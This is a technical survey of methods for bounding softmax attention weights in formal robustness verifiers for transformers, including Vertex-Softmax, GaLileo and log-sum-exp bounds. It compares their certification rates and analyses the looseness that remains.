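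In the following two-class example, tight bounds make the condition more useful rather than making it unnecessary. Suppose the difference between the two scores ranges from −2 to 2, but the rest of the program forces it to be 0, so both probabilities are 0.5. The log-sum-exp lower bound on the correct class is 0.324. The log-sum-exp upper bound on the other class is 0.665, so the condition raises the lower bound to 1 − 0.665 = 0.335. With the stepwise linear upper bound of 0.912, the condition gives a lower bound of only 0.088, which is weaker than the constant lower bound of 0.119.

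The tests ran five small MNIST-trained networks on the first 100 test images. On unchanged images, the average negative log-likelihood was 0.105. For changes of up to 4/256 per pixel, the upper bound on the worst case was as follows:

| Softmax bounds (lower, upper) | Bound on negative log-likelihood | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise linear, stepwise linear | 0.726 | 10.9 |
| Exponential-reciprocal, log-sum-exp | 0.697 | 91.6 |
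| Shifted log-sum-exp, log-sum-exp | 0.690 | 92.4 |

An attack that searched for bad inputs raised the score to 0.407, so the true worst case is between 0.407 and 0.690. The curved bounds closed about a ninth of the original gap and took more than eight times as long. Wei and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and caution that the times show only that the programs can be solved.

On CIFAR-10, the ranking of the two lower bounds reversed. The bound on the negative log-likelihood at 4/256 fell from 3.087 to 2.940 with the exponential-reciprocal lower bound, but only to 3.013 with the shifted log-sum-exp lower bound. The proved ranking is for two classes, so it does not apply to CIFAR-10, which has ten.

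All of these runs impose the condition, so none of them measures its effect. Comparing the runs doesn't reveal the effect either, because the first and second rows of the table differ in both the lower and upper bounds, and the second and third differ only in the lower bound.

### Experiments on attention without the condition

For networks with attention, Wei and colleagues switched to linear bound propagation like that of CROWN and DeepPoly, which can already handle the products of queries, keys and values. They bound each attention weight with one lower and one upper linear function, the tangent planes at the centre of the score box. This format cannot express an equality among the weights.

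They tested three MNIST classifiers of increasing size, A_small, A_med and A_big, on the first 500 test images, and a sentiment classifier on film reviews from the SST-2 collection. The networks' accuracy ranges from 74% for the sentiment classifier to 99% for A_big. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified for some of the settings.

| Network and largest change | Stepwise linear | Exponential-reciprocal | Log-sum-exp | Shifted log-sum-exp |
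|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_small, 6/256 | 61.2 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 76.4 |
| A_med, 4/256 | 60.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| A_med, 6/256 | 11.0 | 34.2 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| A_big, 4/256 | 42.0 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 70.8 |
| A_big, 6/256 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| SST-2, 0.16 | 26.4 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 27.2 |

On MNIST the gains are large. Across the three networks and three sizes of change, the percentages in the paper's table correspond to 1,803 certified cases out of 4,500 with the stepwise bounds and 2,837 with the shifted log-sum-exp bounds. The paper's text gives a total of 2,572 for the shifted bounds, which does not match the table. No version was best everywhere, so Wei and colleagues suggest running several and accepting a proof from any of them.

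On the film reviews, the best bounds certified at most 2.2 percentage points more than the stepwise ones, and all four versions gave identical results for the two smallest changes.

The attention rows in these networks are very short. Before attention, A_small compresses the image to 16 numbers and arranges them as two tokens, and the sentiment classifier does the same with a whole review. A_med and A_big have four tokens. With two tokens, the sum-to-one condition removes all the excess width that remains in a weighted sum when each weight has its own exact range. These networks would therefore have been a natural place to test the condition, but Wei and colleagues did not do so. Their attention results show how much a verifier that ignores the condition gains from better bounds on individual weights.

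Liu and colleagues later tried the log-sum-exp bounds on a three-layer SST transformer in which every word has its own token. For a fixed attack size, replacing the softmax bounds of Shi and colleagues improved the certified lower bound on the margin by 1.2% on average, relative to the size of the original bound. Adding Liu and colleagues' tighter bounds for dot products raised the improvement to 1.6%. This small test suggests that the large gains on MNIST do not carry over to every transformer, perhaps because other steps cause more of the looseness.

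### GaLileo: all the inputs, but one output at a time

*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also avoids splitting softmax into steps, and presents its method as the first linear relaxation for functions of n variables such as softmax. The tangent planes that Wei and colleagues published in April 2023 are also linear functions of all the scores, but the *GaLileo* experiments do not include them.

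The method relies on the fact that an attention weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score. Reversing the sign of the other scores gives a function f that rises with all its inputs x_1, …, x_n. Over a box, f is smallest at the corner l, where every input has its lowest value, and largest at the opposite corner u. The lower linear function touches f at l:

f(l) + Σ_j α_j (x_j − l_j)

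The method sets each slope α_j to the smaller of f's rate of increase in x_j at the corner l and its average rate along the edge of the box from l on which only x_j changes. The upper function touches f at u, and the method chooses its slopes in the same way from the edges that meet there. Since the method treats each input separately, the work grows in proportion to n. Considering every combination of cases for all the inputs would mean checking up to 3^n combinations.

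The printed formulas are not sound for every box, as the three-token example shows. The upper function for the first weight starts from 0.576 at the scores (0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Its slope is 0.243 for the first score and 0.122 for each of the others. At the opposite corner, (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5), it has therefore fallen to

0.576 − 0.243 − 2 × 0.122 = 0.089

but the weight there is really 0.155. The lower function can fail too. If the first score ranges from 2 to 3 and the others from −1 to 0, it reaches 1.023, more than any attention weight can be.

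The mistake is in Zhang and colleagues' printed proof of the general theorem. They divide the increase of f between l and x into one part per input, but then set each part equal to the whole increase, which counts it n times. Slopes no greater than the smallest rate of increase anywhere in the box would be sound but would give looser bounds. Rezazadeh and Davoodi's exact method gave tighter lower bounds than both Wei and colleagues' method and their own version of *GaLileo*. They note that the original *GaLileo* code is not public, so readers cannot check whether the experiments used the printed formulas. If they did, the certified radii below are not guarantees.

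In those experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared *GaLileo* with CROWN-BaF, Shi and colleagues' verifier. For each network, they chose ten correctly classified sentences and found the largest certified radius for each word. In their summary, they report radii up to 3.24 times as large, but the largest ratio in their comparison of the two verifiers is 2.91.

| Collection and number of layers | Ratio of *GaLileo*'s radius to CROWN-BaF's |
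|---|---|
| SST, 3 | 1.00 to 1.09 |
| SST, 6 | 1.16 to 1.38 |
| SST, 12 | 1.16 to 1.31 |
| Yelp, 3 | 1.13 to 1.33 |
| Yelp, 6 | 1.45 to 2.91 |

Each range covers four network widths and three ways of measuring distance. The two verifiers had similar running times, about 5 to 8 seconds per word with three layers and 50 to 75 seconds with twelve.

Zhang and colleagues also built a zonotope version and compared it with DeepT on Yelp. The zonotope version's radii were about 10% larger than DeepT's with three layers, between 18% smaller and 2% larger with six, and 2.3 to 3.1 times as large with twelve. It took about half as long as DeepT. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether either verifier enforced the sum-to-one condition in these runs. DeepT can enforce it, so reporting this might have made the comparison informative about the condition.

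*GaLileo* does not require the softmax outputs to sum to one. It accounts for all the inputs together, but it computes a separate pair of linear functions for each output, with no constraint linking the outputs. In the three-token example, where the lower functions are sound, they add up to 0.83 at the centre of the box, so the remaining 0.17 of the attention could go to any token or to none.

### Why no bounds on single weights can fix the total

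The earlier argument that linear bounds cannot force the weights to sum to one also applies to curved bounds. A convex lower bound and a concave upper bound can be equal throughout the box only if the weight is a linear function of the scores, and softmax is not linear. Whichever of these bounds the verifier uses, they therefore allow totals other than one at some scores in the box.

The tightest concave bounds can leave little uncertainty about the total. With two tokens and a score difference between −1 and 1, the lowest possible concave upper bound on each weight is 0.505 where the scores are equal, so the two weights can total at most 1.009 there. This bound follows a straight line from the left end of the sigmoid curve to the point where the line is tangent to the curve, then follows the curve. If the difference ranges from −3 to 3, the bound at equal scores is 0.563 and the total can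 reach 1.125. Adding the sum-to-one condition fixes the total at exactly one in both cases.

How much the remaining uncertainty loosens the bounds on the weighted sum depends on the coefficients. The next table shows these bounds in the three-token example for two choices of c that differ only by an offset. The verifier takes the tangent planes to the log-sum-exp bounds at the centre of the box, multiplies them by the coefficients, adds them up, and finds the minimum and maximum of the result over the scores.

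| Method | c = (0, 1, 2) | c = (100, 101, 102) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bounds | 0.466 to 1.728 | 47.1 to 174.6 |
| Tangent planes | 0.580 to 1.522 | 86.2 to 121.7 |
| Tangent planes, a_2 replaced by 1 − a_1 − a_3 | 0.579 to 1.421 | 100.579 to 101.421 |
| True range | 0.636 to 1.364 | 100.636 to 101.364 |

Without an offset, the tangent planes account for most of the reduction in the range's width. They reduce it from 1.262 to 0.942, and the condition reduces it further to 0.842 without improving the lower bound. With the offset, the tangent planes still leave a range about 49 times as wide as the true one, and replacing one weight removes nearly all of the excess width.

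In the text-recognition tests described above, *STR-Cert* already used Wei and colleagues' linear bounds, and adding the condition still raised its certification rates.

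## What is the best bound obtainable from score intervals alone?

The methods above bound the attention weights first and then combine those bounds into a bound on the weighted sum. Vertex-Softmax, an algorithm Rezazadeh and Davoodi released in May 2026, bounds the weighted sum directly. It takes the score intervals and the coefficients and computes the exact minimum of c·a over the score box. No sound method given only these inputs can return a tighter lower bound.

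### A ratio instead of a vector of weights

The problem is to minimise c·softmax(s) when each score s_j can take any value between l_j and u_j. Let y_j = exp(s_j). As s_j moves through its interval, y_j moves from exp(l_j) to exp(u_j), and the weighted sum becomes

c·a = (Σ_j c_j y_j) / (Σ_j y_j).

The numerator and the denominator are both linear in y, and each y_j still has an interval of its own.

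This form needs no extra constraint for the sum-to-one condition, because the weights y_j / Σ_k y_k are positive and sum to one for any positive y_j. A verifier loses the condition only when it bounds the weights separately, or bounds the numerator separately from the denominator. Vertex-Softmax does neither, so adding the same constant to every coefficient does not loosen its bound.

### Why n + 1 candidates are enough

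The proof has two steps. For the first, hold every y_j fixed except y_i, and let A be the sum of c_j y_j over the other tokens and D the sum of their y_j. The ratio and its derivative are

(c_i y_i + A) / (y_i + D) and (c_i D − A) / (y_i + D)².

The numerator of the derivative does not contain y_i, so the ratio is increasing, decreasing, or constant over the whole interval. A/D is the average coefficient of the other tokens, so moving attention to token i lowers the weighted sum if c_i is below that average and raises it if c_i is above.

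At least one endpoint of the interval is therefore as good as any point inside it. If we start from any minimum and move the coordinates to their better endpoints one at a time, the ratio never rises, and after n moves every score is at an end of its interval. So the minimum over the score box occurs at one of its corners. Rezazadeh and Davoodi trace this fact about ratios to work by Dinkelbach in 1967.

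A box with n scores has 2^n corners, which is far too many to check for a long row. The second step cuts the number to n + 1. Let ρ be the minimum. Subtracting it from the ratio gives

c·a − ρ = Σ_j (c_j − ρ) y_j / Σ_j y_j.

The denominator is positive, so the sum in the numerator is never negative inside the box, and it is zero at the minimum. The minimising y therefore also minimises Σ_j (c_j − ρ) y_j. Each term involves only one y_j, so each y_j can be chosen independently. The term is smallest when y_j is at its upper bound if c_j < ρ, and at its lower bound if c_j > ρ. If c_j = ρ, the choice of y_j makes no difference.

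At the minimum, then, the tokens with the smallest coefficients have their scores at the top of their intervals, and all the others have theirs at the bottom. ρ is unknown in advance, but once the coefficients are sorted, the only unknown is how many scores are at the top, which is a number from 0 to n. Running totals of the sorted terms give each of the n + 1 ratios in a constant number of operations, so sorting takes most of the running time, which grows as n log n.

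Ataei reaches the same result by differentiating c·a with respect to each score s_j. The derivative is a_j (c_j − c·a), so raising a score lowers the weighted sum exactly when that token's coefficient is below the sum's current value.

In the three-token example, with scores between −0.5 and 0.5 and c = (0, 1, 2), the four candidates are as follows.

| Scores at the top of their intervals | Attention weights | Weighted sum |
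|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1 |
| First | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.636 |
| First and second | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 | 0.733 |
| All three | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1 |

The minimum is 0.636. Reversing the signs of the coefficients and running the algorithm again gives the maximum, 1.364.

The algorithm could stop early. Each time it raises another score, the new ratio is a weighted average of the old ratio and that token's coefficient. The ratio therefore falls while the next coefficient is below it, and never falls again afterwards. In the example, the ratio starts at 1 and drops to 0.636 when the algorithm raises the first score. The next coefficient, 1, is greater than 0.636, so the algorithm could stop there.

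### Where 0.579 falls short

The greedy bound of 0.579 is lower than 0.636 because it uses weights that no scores in the box can produce. Each weight interval is exact by itself, but the intervals omit the fact that their ends come from different corners of the score box.

The missing information is a limit on the ratio of each pair of weights. Since a_i / a_j = exp(s_i − s_j), the score box implies

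a_i ≤ exp(u_i − l_j) a_j

for every pair of tokens. These inequalities are also sufficient. A weight vector comes from the score box if some common factor S puts every S a_j between exp(l_j) and exp(u_j). Such a factor exists when the largest of the lower limits exp(l_j)/a_j does not exceed the smallest of the upper limits exp(u_i)/a_i, which is what the inequalities say.

The set of weight vectors that a score box can produce has flat sides, even though softmax is curved. In the three-token example, this set is a hexagon. The weight intervals cut a larger hexagon out of the triangle, with about 27% more area. The midpoints of the larger hexagon's sides are the corners of the smaller one.

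With c = (0, 1, 2), the weighted sum over the larger hexagon is smallest at a corner outside the true hexagon. With c = (0, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 1), it is smallest along a whole side, and the midpoint of that side is also in the true hexagon, so the two methods gave identical results for those coefficients in the earlier table.

### An older solution from fuzzy-set theory

Fuzzy-set researchers solved this minimisation problem long before anyone applied it to attention. In an interval type-2 fuzzy set, each point x_i belongs to the set to some degree between 0 and 1, and only an interval for that degree is known. The set's centroid is the average of the points weighted by these degrees. Finding the smallest possible centroid means minimising the same ratio, with the points as coefficients and the degrees as the y_i. The exponentials can exceed 1, but subtracting the largest u_j from every score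 brings them into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ratio. Vertex-Softmax already does this to avoid numerical overflow.

Chen, John and colleagues (2017), in *A Direct Approach for Determining the Switch Points in the Karnik-Mendel Algorithm*, describe the solution as well known. The degrees are at their upper limits up to a switch point and at their lower limits after it. The Karnik–Mendel algorithm starts with a guess for the switch point, computes the ratio, moves the switch point to where the sorted coefficients cross that ratio, and repeats the last two steps until the switch point stops changing. In simulations this takes two to six rounds, however many points there are. Chen and colleagues also review an algorithm that uses the early stopping rule above.

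*Revisiting Karnik–Mendel Algorithms in the framework of Linear Fractional Programming* (2017) connects this work to Dinkelbach's. It shows that the Karnik–Mendel algorithm is equivalent to an efficient version of Dinkelbach's method, which uses Newton's method to find the value of ρ at which the smallest possible Σ_j (c_j − ρ) y_j is zero. It also solves the problem with the Charnes–Cooper transformation, which turns a ratio into a linear program. For attention, the transformation adds one variable z, equal to 1 / Σ_j y_j, and gives

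z exp(l_j) ≤ a_j ≤ z exp(u_j) for every j, with Σ_j a_j = 1.

A verifier that already uses a linear programming solver could therefore use 2n inequalities and one equality to describe the exact set of weights for a score box, instead of an inequality for every pair of tokens.

The reduction to n + 1 candidates predates Rezazadeh and Davoodi's work, though they list it as their contribution and do not cite the fuzzy-set literature. They do apply it inside a transformer verifier and measure the gain.

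### In what sense the bound is the best

No sound method that receives only the coefficients and the score intervals can return a higher lower bound than Vertex-Softmax. A sound bound must hold for every score vector in the box, including the one at which c·a is smallest, and Vertex-Softmax returns the value of c·a there. This is true for every choice of coefficients and intervals, not just in the worst case. Once a verifier has this exact minimum, adding curved softmax bounds or the complement bound cannot improve it unless they bring in information beyond the coefficients and intervals.

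The verifier can get new information from relations between the scores. For example, the three earlier scores s_j = 0.45ε_0 + 0.05ε_j mostly move together. Each ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so Vertex-Softmax again gives 0.636 to 1.364 for c = (0, 1, 2). But if the verifier subtracts the common part 0.45ε_0 before computing the intervals, each score ranges only from −0.05 to 0.05, and the same algorithm gives 0.966 to 1.034. This is the true range, slightly narrower than the refined zonotope's 0.964 to 1.036. So although Vertex-Softmax gives the best bound for a given score box, the verifier can often tighten the bound by choosing a better box.

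Like DeepT, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with score differences. It notes that proving one token always receives the most attention doesn't require a softmax bound, because the token with the highest score always has the largest weight.

The optimality result also assumes fixed coefficients, but in a network the value vectors change with the input. The verifier replaces each coefficient with its lowest possible value, and Ataei shows that no method that uses only the score intervals and the ranges of the values can improve on this. Suppose the first of two tokens has score t and value 1 − t, with t between −0.5 and 0.5, and the second has score 0 and value 0. The output is smallest at t = 0.5, where it is 0.622 × 0.5 = 0.311. The verifier combines the lowest score with the lowest value and gets 0.378 × 0.5 = 0.189. In a different network with the same intervals, the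 first token's score and value could depend on separate parts of the input, and the network could output 0.189. No lower bound that is sound for both networks can therefore exceed 0.189.

To get a tighter bound, a method has to track which values go with which scores. Ataei extends the argument in the second step of the proof to do this when the query is fixed and the other tokens vary independently. Each token's score then depends only on that token, so for a given ρ the method can minimize exp(s_j)(v_j − ρ) for each token separately, where v_j is the token's value along the direction being measured. It then looks for the ρ at which these minima sum to zero. In the two-token example, this ρ is 0.311, the true minimum.

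Finally, the result applies to one row at a time. Suppose two rows each have two tokens and c = (0, 1), with scores (d, 0) in one row and (−d, 0) in the other, where d lies between −1 and 1. As d changes, one weighted sum rises and the other falls, and the two always add up to 1. Minimising each row separately gives 0.269 twice, so the lower bound on the total is only 0.538.

### From one row to a certificate

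Rezazadeh and Davoodi build a verifier, Vertex-CROWN, around the algorithm. It uses CROWN to compute an interval for each attention score. As before, the backward pass from the margin gives a constant and each row's fixed coefficients. Vertex-Softmax then finds the minimum for each row, and the verifier adds these minima to the constant.

In a full transformer block, several heads write to each token, a residual connection adds the token's earlier vector, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the result. CROWN first bounds the margin from below by a linear function of the token vectors just after attention, with coefficients γ_i for token i. If W is the matrix through which a head writes its output, then Wᵀγ_i is the direction along which the bound depends on that head's output, and c_j is the smallest value of Wᵀγ_i · v_j over the input region. The verifier bounds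 the residual path separately and adds that bound to the row minima. Since γ_i depends on the wrong class, the verifier repeats the calculation for each wrong class.

This procedure turns every row into a single number, so changes in one row can no longer cancel changes in another row or in the residual path. Ordinary CROWN uses looser softmax bounds but keeps linear functions until it reaches the input, where such changes can cancel. Either can give the higher bound. For full blocks, Rezazadeh and Davoodi therefore compute both and keep the higher one for each wrong class, which is sound because both bounds are sound.

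The hybrid takes much longer than CROWN alone. On a ten-class MNIST model with 16 tokens and four heads, CROWN took 0.11 seconds per image and the hybrid took 1.13 seconds. Nearly all the extra time goes into computing the score intervals, the coefficients and the linear bound for the layers after attention. Rezazadeh and Davoodi estimate that sorting and comparing candidates in Vertex-Softmax takes 0.0002 seconds per image.

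### Tests against other softmax bounds

Rezazadeh and Davoodi checked the algorithm against a search through every corner of the score box for rows of up to 16 tokens. The results agreed to within 5 × 10⁻⁷. With 16 tokens, the full search took 0.114 seconds and Vertex-Softmax took 0.0004 seconds.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi then compared it with the log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues and with their own version of *GaLileo*, using the same score intervals for each method. They tested the methods on synthetic attention problems whose inputs could change by up to 0.02. They ran 600 trials for each row length, 200 from each of three random seeds, but ran *GaLileo* only on rows of up to 16 tokens. In the table, the gap is the difference between the lowest margin an attack found and the certified lower bound, averaged over the trials.

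| Tokens | Certified: log-sum-exp | Certified: *GaLileo* version | Certified: Vertex-Softmax | Gap: log-sum-exp | Gap: *GaLileo* version | Gap: Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.8% | 16.5% | 18.0% | 0.525 | 0.471 | 0.456 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 0.589 | 0.523 | 0.497 |
| 16 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.632 | 0.553 | 0.521 |
| 32 | 0% | not run | 0% | 0.653 | not run | 0.532 |
| 64 | 0% | not run | 0% | 0.671 | not run | 0.541 |
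| 128 | 0% | not run | 0% | 0.677 | not run | 0.543 |

The optimality result guarantees that Vertex-Softmax gives the highest sound lower bound in such a comparison, so the experiment can only measure how much higher it is. Vertex-Softmax closes 13% of the gap left by the log-sum-exp bounds with four tokens and 20% with 128. The rest of the gap comes from other steps, or from the attack missing the worst input. Based on the times in the paper's table, Vertex-Softmax was also 2.2 to 24 times as fast as the log-sum-exp bounds and about 60 to 640 times as fast as the *GaLileo* version.

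None of the tests includes the greedy algorithm, which uses exact weight intervals and the sum-to-one condition, so they do not show how much of the gain would have come from the condition alone.

### Tests on image classifiers

The largest gains were on small attention models trained on MNIST. These models cut each image into patches, apply attention to them, and classify the result with a linear layer. An attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. Each certification rate is a percentage of the test images that the model classifies correctly.

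| Model | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 tokens | 0.02 | 84.0% | 97.2% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

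For the two-digit task, the 16-token results average three training runs with up to 1,000 images each, and the 49-token results average two runs with up to 500 each. The ten-digit results average three runs with up to 500 each. With 16 tokens at ε = 0.03, the gain was 57.5 percentage points, and resampling the training runs gave a range of 39 to 67 points. Because there are so few runs, Rezazadeh and Davoodi use such ranges to describe the runs, not to test significance.

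The average lower bounds suggest why the difference grows with ε. On the two-digit model with 16 tokens, CROWN's average bound on the margin fell from 1.9 at ε = 0.02 to −74.5 at ε = 0.05, while Vertex-CROWN's fell from 4.6 to −2.1. The exact minimum for a row is a weighted average of the row's coefficients, so it cannot fall below the smallest coefficient, however wide the score intervals get. Linear bounds on separate weights have no such floor, because they allow the weights to sum to a value far from one.

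Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested full blocks, with a residual connection and an MLP, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and greyscale CIFAR-10. The certification rate here has a different denominator, the first 100 evaluation images in each of five training runs. They counted every misclassified image as uncertified, so a model's certification rate cannot exceed its accuracy on those images.

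| Model | Accuracy | ε | CROWN | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, four heads | 70.8% | 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, four heads | 70.8% | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, four heads | 70.8% | 0.03 | 0% | 5.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two heads | 67.2% | 0.02 | 9.6% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10, four heads | 34.6% | 0.005 | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10, four heads | 34.6% | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

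On the four-head Fashion-MNIST model at ε = 0.02, the number of certified images rose from 28 to 70 out of 500, or from 5.6% to 14.0%. For comparison with the MNIST table, these counts are 8% and 20% of the 358 images that the models classified correctly. Vertex-CROWN alone also certified 70 images, so adding CROWN did not raise the number.

The hybrid improved the lower bound on 99.7% of those 358 images, by a median of 4.3. At ε = 0.01, it improved the bound on only 31% of them, and the median improvement was zero. When the score intervals are narrow, CROWN's linear bounds on softmax are already accurate, and its ability to cancel terms matters more.

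### Against α-CROWN and branch and bound

CROWN is an easy baseline to beat, because a verifier can get much better results from the same kind of linear bounds by running longer. α-CROWN does this by optimising the slopes of the bounds. Branch and bound splits a problem into parts and bounds each separately, which restores some of the relations between scores that a single box loses. Rezazadeh and Davoodi ran branch and bound with a limit of 600 seconds per problem and counted every unfinished problem as uncertified.

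The first four rows of the table are for small synthetic attention blocks, where d is the length of the token vectors. The last two are for a trained image model with several attention heads and a residual connection, but no MLP.

| Setting | α-CROWN | Vertex-CROWN | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, d = 16, ε = 0.03 | 74.2% | 74.2% | not reported |
| 4 tokens, d = 16, ε = 0.05 | 50.0% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
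| 4 tokens, d = 32, ε = 0.03 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 29.2% |
| 6 tokens, d = 16, ε = 0.03 | 58.3% | 59.1% | not reported |
| Residual block, ε = 0.03 | 41.0% | 33.7% | not reported |
| Residual block, ε = 0.05 | 6.7% | 16.3% | not reported |

The two rows with branch-and-bound results cover only 24 problems each, so the difference between 50.0% and 62.5% is three problems. In the first of these rows, branch and bound proved 12 problems safe, left 10 undecided and failed on two with errors. In the second, it proved seven safe, left 15 undecided and failed on two. It found no counterexample in either row, so it might have proved more problems safe with more time.

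The difference in running time is clearer. Vertex-CROWN took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per problem, and α-CROWN took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds. Branch and bound averaged 268 seconds in one setting and 395 in the other.

On the residual block at ε = 0.03, α-CROWN certified more inputs than Vertex-CROWN and had a higher average lower bound (−0.46 against −2.63). This is consistent with the optimality result because α-CROWN is not limited to score intervals and also uses how the scores and the residual path depend on the same input. Rezazadeh and Davoodi attribute its lead to the residual block giving the optimiser more slopes to improve. At ε = 0.05 the order reverses, with average bounds of −16.3 for α-CROWN and −13.1 for Vertex-CROWN.

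Ataei confirms the threshold result mathematically but tests against CROWN and α-CROWN, not Vertex-CROWN, and so provides no independent check of these certification rates.

A verifier can use both methods. The proof that the hybrid is sound works for any second sound bound, so α-CROWN could replace CROWN. In the setting with four tokens, d = 16 and ε = 0.05, α-CROWN certified one problem that Vertex-CROWN missed but missed four that Vertex-CROWN certified, so running both would have certified 16 of the 24 problems.

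## What looseness remains once the weights must sum to one?

Vertex-Softmax returns the exact minimum of a weighted sum over a score box. Any remaining looseness therefore arises before the verifier forms the box or after it computes the minimum. Rezazadeh and Davoodi name four causes: the verifier ignores how the scores vary together, ignores how the values vary with the scores, takes the worst case of each row separately, and relaxes the layers after attention. In every example below, the weights already sum to one, so requiring them to do so cannot remove the looseness.

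### Scores that move together

Suppose three scores always equal the same number t, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. Each weight is then one third whatever t is, and with c = (0, 1, 2) the weighted sum is exactly 1. But each score by itself ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so the verifier uses the same score box as before, and the best bound it can compute is still 0.636 to 1.364. The lower end requires the first score to be 0.5 while the other two are −0.5, which no input can produce.

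Narrowing the range of t tightens the bound only in proportion. If t ranges from −0.25 to 0.25, the best bound from the box is 0.822 to 1.178, about half as wide as before, but the true value is still exactly 1.

As before, subtracting one score from all three solves this case. When only some of the scores move together, the bound depends on which score the verifier subtracts. With scores (t, 0, t), where t again ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, the first and third weights are equal and the weighted sum is again 1. Subtracting the first score gives (0, −t, 0), which leaves only one score uncertain, and Vertex-Softmax returns exactly 1. Subtracting the second score, which is 0, leaves the scores unchanged, and the bound is 0.680 to 1.320.

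In a real attention head, the scores are harder to bound because each is the product of a query and a key that both change with the input. Ataei proves that this product, not softmax, makes exact certification hard. If the query varies and the tokens range over boxes, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with only two tokens. Once the scores can vary by a constant amount, even approximating the worst case is hard. We should therefore expect an efficient verifier to give loose bounds on some heads, however well it handles softmax.

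### Values that move with the scores

The earlier example with score t and value 1 − t showed what a verifier loses by combining the lowest score with the lowest value. The size of this loss can depend on whether the verifier is computing a lower or an upper bound. Suppose the first token's score and value are both t, with t between −1 and 1, and the second token's are both 0. The output is then t / (1 + exp(−t)), which ranges from −0.269 to 0.731.

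The verifier's lower bound of −0.731 is loose, because reaching it would require t to be −1 and 1 at once. Its upper bound of 0.731 is exact, because the highest value and the highest score occur at the same t.

### Worst cases taken row by row

In the earlier example with scores (d, 0) in one row and (−d, 0) in the other, the row minima added up to only 0.538, although the true total is always 1.

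Linear bounds give a tighter result here, although they are less accurate for each individual row. The linear lower bounds on the two weighted sums are 0.466 − 0.197d and 0.466 + 0.197d. When the verifier adds them, d cancels, leaving a lower bound of 0.932.

The loss can accumulate over many rows. A block with 16 tokens and four heads has 64 rows, and Vertex-CROWN sums 64 separate minima for each wrong class. Real rows may not cancel as neatly as this pair, but if the 64 rows formed 32 such pairs, the sum of the row minima would fall 14.8 below the true total, and the linear bounds would fall about 2.2 below it.

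### Relaxing the layers after attention

Let z = c·a − 1 in the three-token example with independent scores, so that z ranges from −0.364 to 0.364. Both ends are exact. Now let the next layers compute

max(0, z) − 0.5z

which equals half the absolute value of z and is never negative.

A linear verifier bounds this from below by replacing max(0, z) with a line αz, which is sound for any slope α between 0 and 1. The lower bound is −0.182 with α = 0 or α = 1. With α = 0.5, the two terms cancel and the bound is 0, the true minimum. α-CROWN can find this slope by optimisation. But no single line matches max(0, z) on both sides of zero, so the bound on a combination of many neurons will usually be somewhat loose even with the best slopes.

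### Measurements on very small networks

Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured these losses on networks with two input variables, small enough to compare the bounds with values computed on a dense grid of inputs. Each number in the table is an average over random seeds, and the inputs can change by up to 0.20.

| Test | Gain from exact softmax | Loss: independent scores | Loss: separate values | Loss: separate rows | Loss: later layers | Total remaining |
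|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One row of attention | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.157 | – | – | 0.205 |
| Two rows with a residual connection | 0.168 | 0.228 | – | 0.151 | – | 0.379 |
| Attention followed by ReLU | – | – | – | – | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The first column of numbers shows how much higher the Vertex-Softmax bound is than the log-sum-exp bound of Wei and colleagues on the same score boxes. This difference is not part of the remaining loss. The last column is the sum of the losses in the middle columns.

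With one row, the separate treatment of values causes 0.157 of the remaining gap of 0.205, or 77%. If the log-sum-exp bound had added 0.048 to the final result, exact softmax removed about a fifth of the original gap. With two rows, the same calculation gives about 31%.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi conclude that the main remaining losses come from the values and any later layers. The table supports this only in part. In the two-row test, the largest loss comes from treating the scores as independent. The ReLU test attributes its whole gap of 0.625 to the later layers, so it cannot rank the causes. A grid can also miss the true minimum between its points, which would make the measured gaps slightly too large. None of the tests shows how the losses divide in a network of practical size. But Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*,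 enlarged the certified radius in more than 85% of their cases by tightening only the dot-product bounds, and Liu and colleagues also gained precision that way.

### Keeping the product of query and key

A verifier can avoid some of these losses by converting to intervals later. Suppose one coordinate of a query is 1 + 0.5ε and the matching coordinate of a key is 1 − 0.5ε, with the same noise symbol ε. Their product is 1 − 0.25ε², which lies between 0.75 and 1. Interval arithmetic discards the shared symbol and gives a range of 0.25 to 2.25.

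A polynomial zonotope can store the product exactly, because it allows powers and products of noise symbols. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses such sets with added constraints, including one that requires the weights in each row to sum to one. To prove that a token always receives the most attention, it subtracts the scores as polynomials and bounds the difference, using the fact that ε² is never negative.

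On a small model with token vectors of length 16, the number of queries this method certified matched the number that random sampling and attacks had failed to refute at all six perturbation sizes. CROWN's certification rate was between 7.5 and more than 40 percentage points lower. Since this question needs no softmax bound, the difference comes from keeping the query-key products.

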